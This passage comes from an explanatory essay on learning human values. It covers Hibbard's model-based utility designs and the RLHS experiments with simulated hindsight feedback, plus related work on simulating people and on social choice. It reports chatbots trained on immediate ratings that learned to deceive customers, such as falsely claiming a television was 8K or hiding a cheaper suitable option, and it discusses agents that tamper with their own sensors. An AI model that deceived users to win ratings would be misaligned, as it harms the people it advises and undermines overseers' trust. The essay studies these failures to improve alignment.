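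Hibbard addresses this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) by calculating the score from the state of the world in the agent's learned model. The agent infers this state from its actions and observations. If it has tampered with the gauge, its model includes the tampering, so a low reading is no longer evidence of a low river.

In a small example from his book, an agent scores 1 whenever its action matches a variable it can't observe directly. It can guess the variable correctly 99% of the time by observing the rest of its environment, but only half the time if it uses the delusion box, so it doesn't use the box.

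This gives an agent a reason to keep observing only if the world is partly random, because an agent with a perfect model of a fully predictable world could stop observing. The designers must also find the things they care about in a model the agent built itself, which is the same difficulty as with Soares's diamonds. Errors in the model also cause errors in the score. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head.

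### An agent that only learns

The designers still need a utility function to apply to the model. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), doubts that people can write one down. He relies on a survey of psychological research by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, which includes an experiment where men chose between photographs of two women. The researchers sometimes secretly gave a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. Like Soares, Hibbard proposes learning values from examples instead, a method that had already improved translation software.

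Learning human values well would take a powerful AI system, but a powerful system isn't safe until it has learned them. Hibbard therefore splits the work between two agents. The first learns a model of the world, including a model of each person in it, and takes no other action. The second uses this model to decide what to do.

A model learned only by watching would say little about how people respond to an AI system's actions. Hibbard fills this gap with a large number of surrogate agents of about human ability. Each talks to one person, and none of them communicate with each other, so none can build up a model of society. The first agent observes these conversations, along with people's dealings with each other and with physical objects, for as long as the designers choose. It then reports the program q that maximises

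P(h₀ | q) · 4^(−|q|)

Here h₀ is the record of everything observed, P(h₀ | q) is the probability that the program q would produce it, and |q| is the program's length in bits. The second factor favours short programs, since each extra bit divides the score by four.

Hibbard proves that this agent will report the best model accurately and do nothing else. The agent's only goal is to maximise the score above, which depends on the record and the program. The record is complete before the calculation begins, so no report can change it, and the agent can raise the score only by finding a better program. The record might contain enough information to work out what people plan to do with the report, but the agent never makes predictions, so it can't choose a report for its effects. Hibbard admits that this may seem obvious, but thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be subtle.

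The proof is sound for the agent Hibbard defines, but it treats that agent as an exact calculation. Any real system would have to approximate, and the proof doesn't cover what an approximate search might do. Hibbard simply assumes that the surrogates are safe. The argument also depends on the record being finished before the report, so its protection no longer applies when the second agent later relearns the model from a record that its own actions have helped to create.

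### Interviewing the model

The second agent considers possible courses of action, works out the futures each might lead to, and chooses the action with the highest expected total score over time. Each step into the future multiplies a score's weight by a factor γ, which Hibbard sets just below 1 so that distant consequences still matter. If a step is a year, an outcome 50 years away keeps about 60% of its weight when γ is 0.99, but only 0.5% when γ is 0.9.

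The score comes from his equations (8) to (12), given here in simplified notation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h₀ | The agent's record up to the present |
| h′ | A possible longer record, continuing into the future |
| z₀ | One detailed version of the past and present that fits h₀ |
| z′ | One detailed version of the future that fits h′ |
| z″ | One possible run of an interview with a modelled person |
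| w(z″) | The rating, from 0 to 1, that the person gives in that run |
| R_d(z′, z) | The rating that person d, as they are in z, gives to the future z′ |

The agent never knows the exact state of the world, so equation (8) averages over the possibilities:

(8) u(h′) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | h′, q) · u₀(h′, z′)

Suppose the agent expects certain readings from the finished dam. Given those readings, there is a 0.9 probability that the dam is sound, which scores 0.8, and a 0.1 probability that its foundations are cracked, which scores 0.2. The record's utility is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

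To find the score u₀ for one version of the future, Hibbard first considers asking the modelled people who live in it:

(9) R_d(z′, z′) = Σ_z″ P(z″ | z′) · w(z″) / Σ_z″ P(z″ | z′)

The model is partly random, so the same person may answer differently in different runs, and the equation averages the answers. It divides by the total probability of an answer to exclude runs in which the person doesn't answer within the time limit. If a modelled resident answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, answers 0.5 with probability 0.3, and otherwise gives no answer, the rating is (0.48 + 0.15) / 0.9 = 0.7.

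The agent has the modelled person rate one future after another, including many that the real person would never have thought of, so nobody has to describe their values in general terms. For young children, it can use ratings from models of their parents.

### Why the judges come from the present

Equation (9) has the same fault as the happiness recogniser, because the agent can change future people. The agent might build the dam and use drugs or years of propaganda to make the residents love the reservoir.

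| Plan | Rating by the people living in that future | Rating by their present selves |
|---|---|---|
| Build levees and leave the residents' values alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Build the dam and alter the residents | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Under equation (9), the agent alters the residents. Hibbard avoids this by having people rate the future as they are now:

(10) R_d(z′, z₀) = Σ_z″ P(z″ | z₀) · w(z″) / Σ_z″ P(z″ | z₀)

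The plan to alter people now scores 0.10, which is lower than the score for the levees. The agent can still change what people will want, but this now raises its score only if their present selves approve of the change.

To get such a rating, the agent runs two copies of the model, one set in the present and one in the future being rated. It connects them so that a modelled resident in the present can explore a short period of that future by sight and sound. The resident might walk along the reservoir, look for the cemetery and listen to the neighbours before giving a number.

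The agent isn't certain about the present either, so it averages over the versions of the present that fit its record:

(11) R_d(z′, h₀) = Σ_z₀ P(z₀ | h₀, q) · R_d(z′, z₀)

In the book, Hibbard writes the result as a utility function with three arguments, u(h_m, h_x, h′). The model comes from the record h_m, the judges are people as they are at the end of h_x, and h′ is the future they rate. Setting h_x equal to h′ brings back the fault in equation (9), while setting it equal to h_m makes present-day people the judges. The book also has the agent update its judges as humanity changes, since few people would want a world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

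Present judges may reject changes that would be improvements. A resident who despises the valley families may give a low rating to a future in which he has come to respect them. In an essay comparing his work with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Hibbard (2019) calls it "an interesting question" how people would rate futures in which their values had changed. If they rate every such future badly, the design protects them from manipulation but also preserves their prejudices. The design would do little to prevent manipulation if people were easily persuaded to rate a future highly because its inhabitants seemed content.

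The tour may change the judges, as with Shah's imagined experiments, and it shows them only a short stretch of each future. An agent that compares a great many futures may choose one that looks good during the tour but contains harms the judges don't see.

### Giving more weight to low ratings

The last equation combines the ratings of the N people on a list:

(12) u₀(h′, z′) = Σ_d f(R_d(z′, h₀)) / N

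The designers draw up the list before the second agent starts. If the list included anyone who might exist in the future, the agent could raise its score by creating people who are easy to please.

The function f is concave, meaning that it always rises but gets less steep as it does. Raising a low rating therefore adds more to the total than raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard doesn't choose a particular function, but f(u) = 1 − e^(−3u) has the right shape. Suppose one resident rates the dam 0.2, another rates it 0.9, and both rate the levees 0.5.

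| Option | Ratings | Plain average | Ratings after f | Average after f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.451 and 0.933 | 0.692 |
| Levees | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.777 and 0.777 | 0.777 |

The dam wins on a plain average, but the levees win after the weighting because the first resident's low rating counts for more.

How far this protects a minority depends on the function, which someone has to choose. Suppose nine residents rate the dam 0.9, the tenth rates it 0.1, and all ten rate the levees 0.6. With the same f, the dam wins by 0.865 to 0.835, and the tenth resident loses her home. If the 3 in the formula becomes a 10, the levees win by 0.998 to 0.963, and she keeps it.

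Hibbard considered a stricter rule, based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which would have the agent maximise the lowest rating. One person who rated every future 0 would make all the options equal, even if other people strongly preferred some of them. He also thought the rule politically unrealistic, because even the most progressive societies help people other than the worst off. In 2019 he called his compromise "a hack", but knew of no good theoretical answer.

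Deaths cause a similar problem once the agent starts to update its judges. Suppose three people rate a future 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which averages 0.6. If the first person dies and the agent drops his rating, the average rises to 0.8. The agent would therefore gain from the deaths of discontented people, the danger Hibbard had noticed in 2001. To prevent this, he gives a dead judge a rating of 0, which lowers the average to 0.53.

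Even with f, the sum treats one person's 0.7 as comparable with another's. Hibbard concedes that this has no rigorous basis and compares the fixed range from 0 to 1 to "one person, one vote". The comparison isn't exact, because a resident who rates every future between 0.4 and 0.6 has much less influence than a neighbour who uses the whole scale. Whether any rule can combine such ratings fairly is a general problem in the theory of voting and welfare.

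### What the second agent might still do

Hibbard offers no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He also points out that looking at a future is different from living in it, and that human values don't meet the conditions for a utility function. Those conditions require that a person can compare any two outcomes and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The equations turn people's answers into numbers whether or not their preferences meet these conditions.

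Hibbard claims that the agent won't cause human extinction as a side effect of its plans. Every sane person gives extinction a rating close to the minimum, so the utility function will too, and the agent acts to raise its utility. This is a good reason to think the agent won't aim at extinction, but the agent might still risk it. Suppose everyone rates a cautious plan 0.8. A bolder plan has a 99% chance of a future that everyone rates 0.9 and a 1% chance of extinction, rated 0. With f as above, the bold plan scores 0.923 and the cautious one 0.909, so the agent takes the risk. Because ratings can't go below 0, people can't show how much worse extinction is than an ordinary bad outcome.

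By the same reasoning, Hibbard argues that the agent will avoid anything a large majority of people abhor. He is more cautious about majorities in his book, where he notes that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery lasted for decades in the United States under a democratic constitution.

Russell's machines would pursue only human preferences, would start out uncertain what those are, and would learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard finds close parallels to all three principles in his own design, but the parallel with the second seems looser than he suggests, which is another weakness. His first agent reports only the most probable program, and the second agent acts on it. A rival program with quite different models of the residents has no influence on the decision, even if it is only somewhat less probable. Some uncertainty can remain within the chosen program, which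 may give several possible answers for the same person. But Dewey's agent, which averages over many candidate utility functions, would take the rival into account and might choose the levees because of it.

The fuller design in Hibbard's book combines eight components, and he warns that a proposal this complex probably contains errors.

### Whether the modelled people would answer like the real ones

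In principle, a finite search can find the best program for a finite record. A program that lists every observation in a table will always reproduce the record, and any longer program must score lower, so the search can stop at that length. But a program that lists only 1,000 bits of observations must be at least about 1,000 bits long, and there are roughly 10^301 programs of that length. Hibbard accepts that the equations can't be computed exactly with the resources of this universe. He suggests sampling some of the possible futures and dividing the model into smaller parts, such as a separate model for conversations with each person.

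Even then, for a town of 20,000 people, three options and 1,000 sampled futures per option, the agent would need 60 million interviews, and more if it asked each person about each future several times.

The quality of the answers matters more than their number. Hibbard compares the agent to a long-married person who can finish their partner's sentences. But married people learn this from years of ordinary life, and the agent would need to predict how people respond to futures unlike anything in its record. The preference for short programs makes this harder. The best program includes a detail that takes 100 bits to describe only if that detail makes the record at least 4^100 times more probable. If a resident's attachment to the cemetery has never affected anything she said or did in the record, the best program will leave it out, and the reservoir covering the cemetery may hardly affect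 her model's rating.

Hibbard expects averaging over many people to smooth out individual inconsistencies, which works if their errors are independent. With 10,000 modelled residents whose ratings are each typically off by 0.2 in either direction, the average would be off by only about 0.002. But the same program models all the residents, so their ratings can share an error. If it sets every resident's rating of reservoirs 0.1 too high, the average will also be 0.1 too high, however many residents are included.

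The design partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to the happiness recogniser. Modelled people shown a galaxy of smiley faces would presumably be appalled, because they would judge it by everything they care about, as real people would. This works only if the model captures how people think about new cases and hasn't just learned a pattern in their past answers. Otherwise, a powerful agent can exploit the model just as it could exploit the happiness recogniser.

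Real people could check some of the ratings. Hibbard's book describes a system for testing a proposed AI agent in a simulated world. The agent's designers then explore the resulting futures on screen, much as meteorologists examine several runs of a weather forecast. The simulation must finish before anyone looks, so that the agent can't gain by bribing the viewers. Designers could use a similar display to show real residents a sample of futures and compare the residents' ratings with those from the models of them. This would reveal errors in how the models rate futures that people can understand in an afternoon, but the agent might choose a future that they can't.

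### Whether the models could be harmed

A more faithful model of a person would give better ratings, but it might also have experiences of its own. Hibbard has reason to take this possibility seriously, because he believes that the physical brain explains the mind and that people will one day build conscious machines. In an early paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* of intelligent machines, he described consciousness as a simulator that lets a brain process experiences that aren't occurring, and he expected advanced machines to simulate human social life in detail. In 2001 he wrote that people must accept responsibility for the happiness of the intelligent machines they create.

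If the modelled people can suffer, the agent could do great harm before it acts in the world. To learn that a collapsing dam is a bad outcome, it has to simulate the collapse and the families in the valley below. It then shows the result to modelled present-day residents, some of whom see their own children drown. It may repeat this thousands of times with small variations, discarding each copy once it has the rating. Equation (12) leaves out this suffering because the list contains only real people. A present-day judge might object to a future full of suffering simulations, but the agent asks the judges about the results of its actions, not about the interviews it uses to choose them.

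It may be possible to predict someone's rating without recreating anything they would feel. A wife can know that her husband would hate the reservoir without simulating him hating it. The short programs that the first agent prefers might be closer to this kind of knowledge than to a simulated brain. But the design needs modelled people who can explore an unfamiliar world and form an opinion of it, which takes much more than knowing their tastes. Nobody knows how much detail that requires, or at what point a model would begin to have experiences.

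Consent doesn't settle the matter either. Hibbard calls his agents "very intrusive" and suggests a contract in which people agree to be modelled in return for having their values count. But a resident who signs it consents only for herself, and if her model has feelings, the model has to watch the dam collapse without having consented.

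## Feedback on simulated outcomes in language model training

Hibbard's agent would show people a future before asking them to rate it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Princeton University tried a much smaller version of this with working language models. They trained chatbots to advise customers. Before an evaluator rated a piece of advice, a world model simulated what would happen to a customer who followed it. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

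Ordinary RLHF collects foresight feedback, a rating given before anyone knows the consequences. That may be enough for judging a poem, but the value of advice depends on the decision it leads to, and someone who has just finished talking to a chatbot has to guess how that decision will turn out. RLHS collects hindsight feedback, a rating given after the evaluator has seen real or simulated consequences.

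### Why foresight rewards false hopes

Liang and colleagues start from the user's utility after the conversation ends. At each step t the world is in a state s_t, the user takes an action a_t, and r measures how much the user likes the result. In slightly simplified notation, the total over N further steps is

U = Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)

where γ gives later steps less weight, as in Hibbard's design. The two kinds of feedback correspond to two ways of estimating this total:

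foresight value = the average of U over the states that the user believes in, b(s | z)

hindsight value = the average of U over the states that the world model predicts, W(s)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. It affects what the user does next in both cases, so advice that leads to a bad purchase can lower either value. But z also determines the beliefs used in the foresight value, and the chatbot's answer shapes z. A chatbot can therefore raise its foresight rating either by helping the user decide well or by making a poor decision look good.

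One of the team's shopping cases shows the difference. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Only the chatbot can see the prices and features below.

| Television | Price | Resolution | Utility if the customer buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it turns out not to be 8K |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a television without the required feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable television, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

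A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that television B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer chose B. The same model trained with hindsight recommended C. When the conversation ends, the customer who chose B expects an 8K television for $428 less than C costs. An evaluator comparing the two conversations at that point has good reason to prefer the one with the false claim, but will prefer the honest one after learning that B isn't 8K.

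This works even if the world model is uncertain about B. Suppose it assigns a 20% probability to B being 8K. The expected value of buying B is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Buying C has a value of 1 if B isn't 8K and 1,010 / 1,438 = 0.70 if it is, so its expected value is 0.94. The chatbot can't raise the 20% by making bolder claims, because the designers leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt included the conversation and the world model treated the claim as certain, buying B would score 1, and the false answer would again score highest.

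Liang and colleagues correctly conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, even when the simulation is inaccurate. However, the chatbot can still benefit from existing errors. If the world model always assumed that an unspecified television was 8K, training would favour recommending B. In the river town, if the world model underestimated how fast reservoirs fill with silt, an adviser would learn to recommend dams, even though it had never influenced a simulation.

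The team also proves that evaluators make better comparisons when they see further ahead. If evaluators see N steps, the steps they miss can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and evaluators see 50 steps. If γ is 0.9, the error can be about 0.05, when the largest possible total is 10. If γ is 0.99, the error can be about 60, when the largest possible total is 100. The guarantee is therefore strong for a television but weak for a dam, whose distant consequences matter. It also covers only the error from steps that evaluators don't see, not mistakes in the steps they do see.

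### The experiments

Liang and colleagues built three artificial settings, in which a chatbot advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The information about a feature could be favourable, unfavourable or missing.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two fairly small language models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. For each setting, the team collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, plus 1,200 separate test examples. They trained some chatbots with DPO and others with a reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

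Partial hindsight gave the simulated customer limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase had the required feature, while full hindsight (the team's term is "oracle") gave complete information. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
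| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, because no other outcome scores below zero. They were instructed to give the top rating for accurate information and the bottom rating for misleading information. They still gave mostly top ratings because they could not tell which they had received.

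Hindsight removed most of this gap between satisfaction and utility, even when the small model simulated the outcomes less accurately. But utility reached only 0.18, slightly above the 0 a customer would get by never buying anything. Even a perfect adviser would average less than 1, because sometimes no option has the required feature. Full hindsight aligned satisfaction with utility. In the restaurant and course settings, as in shopping, immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

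Partial hindsight also allowed a different kind of deception. In one case a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable. The customer bought A and would have found that its racks were adjustable. The utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but a customer who never learns about B can't penalise the chatbot for hiding it. Similarly, residents who watch a simulation of the dam may be satisfied with it because nobody has shown them the levees.

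### Tests on people and on other tasks

To check the results with real people, the team recruited 200 participants online and split them evenly among ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Each participant had a requirement for the item, asked about features or prices, read answers the team had generated beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item.

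| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share regretting the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Liang and colleagues found that the first rating was correlated with true utility among the honest chatbot's users, but found no significant correlation among the other chatbot's users. This study is the best evidence for RLHS because real people made the choices and gave the ratings. Still, nobody spent their own money or received a television, the study took about five minutes, and its ten scenarios cover few of the things a chatbot might lie about.

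A separate study checked whether Llama-3.1-70B was a fair substitute for human raters. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time. Its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten would not be very surprising even if the true rate were about 75%. Comparing the model's preferred shop with the majority's choice also doesn't show how many people disagreed.

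Training on shopping alone also changed the model's scores on unrelated tests. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented facts, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before this training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight. On TrustLLM, which measures several aspects of trustworthiness, it refused to reveal private information 62% of the time before training, 58% after immediate feedback and 71% after hindsight. Hindsight also did slightly better on a measure of how far the model changed its answers to suit the user's preferences. The published tables give no margins of error. The results suggest that learning to mislead shoppers can make a model slightly less reliable elsewhere, but most of the gains from hindsight over the original model are modest.

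RLHS is a working example of learning from simulated outcomes, but its outcomes are very simple. The product either has or lacks a feature that someone has already listed, the customer finds out at once, and the purchase affects nobody else. A language model supplied both the outcomes and the ratings used in training. The customer's aim was fixed in advance, so the evaluator never had to decide what was worth wanting. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long processes with many stages.

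### Choosing which futures to ask about

Researchers had used ratings of imagined events to train AI systems before RLHS. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method for reinforcement learning agents. The system generates hypothetical behaviour, a person rates it, and a reward model learns from the ratings. The agent acts using the reward model only after this training.

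The system searches for four kinds of behaviour to show the person. The first is behaviour the reward model is most uncertain about, where an answer is likely to change the model. The second is behaviour the model rates highest, so that the person can catch errors before an agent exploits them. The third is behaviour the model rates lowest, which lets the system learn about dangerous situations without entering them. The fourth is behaviour unlike anything the system has shown before. Reddy and colleagues report that agents trained this way performed at least twice as well as those trained by earlier methods when moved to environments with different starting conditions.

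RLHS shows evaluators the consequences of whatever answer the chatbot gave. ReQueST also chooses which futures to show, which matters when people have time to rate only a few. In the river town, one kind of query would show residents the plan that the value model rated highest, so they could point out that it buried the cemetery. Choosing queries about which the system is uncertain partly addresses Soares's worry that it would spend weeks asking about wind patterns. It doesn't help when the system is confident and wrong about something its simulations leave out.

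*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang et al., 2024) presents MATRIX, a method in which a language model imagines the social scene that would follow from a user's instruction. The model plays every character and uses what happens to improve its answer, without asking people about each case. For example, if asked how to get tenants out of a valley quickly, it might play a landlord, a tenant with a newborn baby and a local reporter, and then change its advice.

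The method is meant to replace a fixed list of rules, which can't anticipate every situation, with an understanding of who might be hurt. This could bring out information that a model has learned but wouldn't otherwise use. But if the model doesn't identify the tenants as affected, the simulated scene will leave them out. The method also lacks the separation that RLHS depends on, since one model generates the answer, simulates the consequences and evaluates them. A mistake about evictions could affect all three steps without producing a contradiction that would reveal it.

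### How well language models predict people

A simulation of the dam has to predict what people will do and think. Language models have done surprisingly well at one version of this task. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants in total and measured 469 effects, such as how much a message changed people's support for a policy.

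The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a profile of an imaginary participant, the message and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for many profiles and compared the simulated answers of people who had and hadn't seen the message. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so GPT-4 wasn't just remembering results. The *Nature* paper also reports high correlations for such studies, with accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

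A high correlation means that the model usually put the effects in the right order, but their predicted sizes could still be wrong. Predictions that were all double the real effects would have a correlation of 1. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the paper that GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. A model that is good at choosing between two leaflets about the dam could still badly misjudge whether either would change many minds. People forecasting the same experiments also overestimated the effects, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* (2026), and combining their forecasts with the model's was more accurate than using either alone.

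Accuracy fell on a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though Ashokkumar and colleagues found the correlations comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Other researchers have found similar limits. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In the dam case, for example, compensation might reconcile landowners to moving but make little difference to tenants. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another project, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of field experiments with about 78% accuracy but did worse on studies of gender and on non-Western settings.

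Predicting opinions seems to be harder than predicting changes in them. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The researchers created "digital twins" of thousands of people who had answered recent Pew surveys, and asked the twins the same questions (*Methodology*, 2026). Over nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. On about 28% of the questions, the average difference was more than 15 points.

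This fits the good results on experiments. If a model overstates support for dams by ten points among both people who saw a leaflet and people who didn't, the error disappears when researchers subtract one figure from the other. The error would also cancel out when residents compare two dams, but perhaps not when they compare a dam with levees.

The twins tracked changes in public opinion and awareness poorly. *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), another part of the Pew study, reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins' figure stayed at 46%. Data centres had only recently become a public issue, and a quarter of Americans said they had heard a lot about them, compared with 3% of the twins. A proposed dam would raise the same difficulty, because opinion about it would depend on events that no training text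 describes.

The twins also disagreed with each other much less than real people did. *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins thought China gained more than the United States from trade between them. Only 42% of the real respondents thought so, and 19% weren't sure. If simulated residents agree this closely, even a good aggregation rule can't protect a minority whose views are missing from the simulation.

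### Choices between whole lives

Life stories are somewhat closer to simulated futures than short opinion questions are. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked a sample of Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 which of two completed lives they would prefer for themselves. Each story described someone's work, family, friendships and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. The sample, weighted to resemble the population, contained 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers ran the model before publishing any results, so it could not have learned the results from its training text.

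Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and about 68% when it reasoned first, so it predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is partly because people are much less consistent than the model. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that about 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life in an average pair. They estimate that the model identifies that life 86% of the time when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

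A value model also needs to capture how much of one good people would give up for another. GPT-5.4 matched people's trade-offs better when it answered directly than when it reasoned. The published coefficients imply that it weighted longer life relative to income about 45% more than people did when answering directly, and about 127% more when reasoning. It weighted the work-hardship detail about 31% less than people did when answering directly, and 75% more when reasoning. The estimates are imprecise, and only the 127% differs reliably from the human figure, but they show that a model can get better at predicting choices while getting worse at matching the trade-offs behind them. People's choices also depended slightly on which story came first, and GPT-5.4, when answering directly, had a bias about five times as strong in the opposite direction.

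Hibbard's design needs a separate model of each resident, but the results on this are discouraging. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender and family situation, then added their answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and hardship. Neither improved its predictions much. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also reports on a study in which digital twins failed to reproduce the views of the individuals they represented. The model seems to predict what a typical American would prefer, which may be of little use to a resident whose family has lived in the valley for six generations.

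In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) found a way to make simulated individuals more accurate. A language model reads a real conversation between a person and an AI assistant and writes a description of the person. A second model uses the description to play that person in a new conversation. A judge compares the new conversation with the original and explains what the description missed, and the first model revises the description. They too call this explanation hindsight feedback, but they use it to correct the description of a user rather than the advice given to one.

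Over 700 conversations, the average score for how closely the simulated conversation resembled the real one rose from 3.41 out of 10 to 4.93 after one revision and 6.10 after ten. Mehri and colleagues also trained a small model to write better descriptions at the first attempt, and report that it outperformed GPT-5.5 at this. The revisions worked because the judge could compare the simulated conversation with the real one, which isn't possible when simulating how a resident will talk about the reservoir in 2060.

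### Keeping the simulator and the judge apart

In the life-story study, the researchers supplied the whole story, so GPT-5.4 only had to judge it, not predict how anyone's life would go. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how much this difference can matter in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*. They tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option on a list without writing out any reasoning.

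In one test, Jev played simple games in which two players each choose one of three actions and a table lists the payoffs for every combination. The researchers singled out games in which the action with the highest average payoff is a bad reply to what a rational opponent would do. Jev chose correctly in only 33% of these games, about as often as by guessing. When the researchers told it the opponent's action, it chose correctly in 98%. When asked separately to predict the opponent's action, Jev was right 90% of the time. When a program put Jev's prediction into a second question, Jev chose correctly in 94% of the games.

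The same thing happened in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. When told to put a clean knife in a drawer, Jev tended to carry the dirty knife straight to the drawer, because the task mentions the drawer but not the sink. It completed 31% of the games on its own and 87% when a program showed it what each command would lead to.

These results support the separation in RLHS and in Hibbard's design, where one component predicts outcomes and another judges them. However, they come from a single model that answers without written reasoning, and a model that reasons at length may be better at doing both at once. The tasks also had correct answers that a program could check. In ALFWorld, the program looked ahead by running a copy of the game, a perfect simulator of the kind the town does not have for its river.

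Separating prediction from judgement also has a drawback, because a good judge who trusts a bad simulation will confidently make the wrong choice. When Jev mispredicted the opponent's action, it still gave the best reply to the action it had predicted in 24 of 26 cases. Residents who rate a convincing film of the reservoir can be misled in much the same way.

### A future that nobody can check

The experiments in Ashokkumar and colleagues' collection mostly measured what people said soon after reading a text. People in the life-story study spent a median of 2.2 minutes on each choice. A simulation of the dam would have to predict what people do over decades, and each prediction would depend on earlier ones. Suppose the simulation moves forward a year at a time and has a 0.95 probability of getting each year's main development right, independently of the other years. The chance of getting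 all fifty years right is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Some errors would cancel or make no difference, but others would grow. If the simulation wrongly predicts that the young people leave in the fifth year, it will also get the schools, house prices and support for a second dam wrong.

RLHS's method of comparison has a further problem when outcomes depend on chance. Whether a television is 8K doesn't, so one simulated outcome is enough. But a dam that collapses in 5% of simulated futures and does better than the levees in the rest would win about 95% of comparisons between single futures. As with the verdicts on the twenty towns, this would be true however deadly the collapse was.

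Researchers know that GPT-4 predicted effects twice as large as the real ones in survey experiments because the real results were available. With a fifty-year forecast, the town would discover the error only after living with it. Designers could test a world model on the past by asking it to predict the consequences of a dam built in 1925 from what people knew then. But a current language model has probably been trained on accounts of how such dams turned out, so hindsight would bias its forecast as it biased Fischhoff's students. A model like talkie, trained only on text from before 1930, would avoid this problem and give a fairer test of long forecasts, though only for the kinds of consequence that someone later wrote down.

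## Combining judgements that disagree

The town's residents would disagree about the dam and the levees even with perfect forecasts of both. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes three choices designers must make before an AI system can follow a whole society's values: whose judgements count (standing), how to find out what each of those people thinks (measurement), and how to combine the answers into one view (aggregation).

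Baum argues that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by letting society decide, because society has no single view until someone has made the three choices, and different choices can lead to opposite results. Designers can't leave the choices to the AI system either. It could hold a vote on who gets to vote, but someone would first have to decide who takes part in that vote. In the United States and other countries, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

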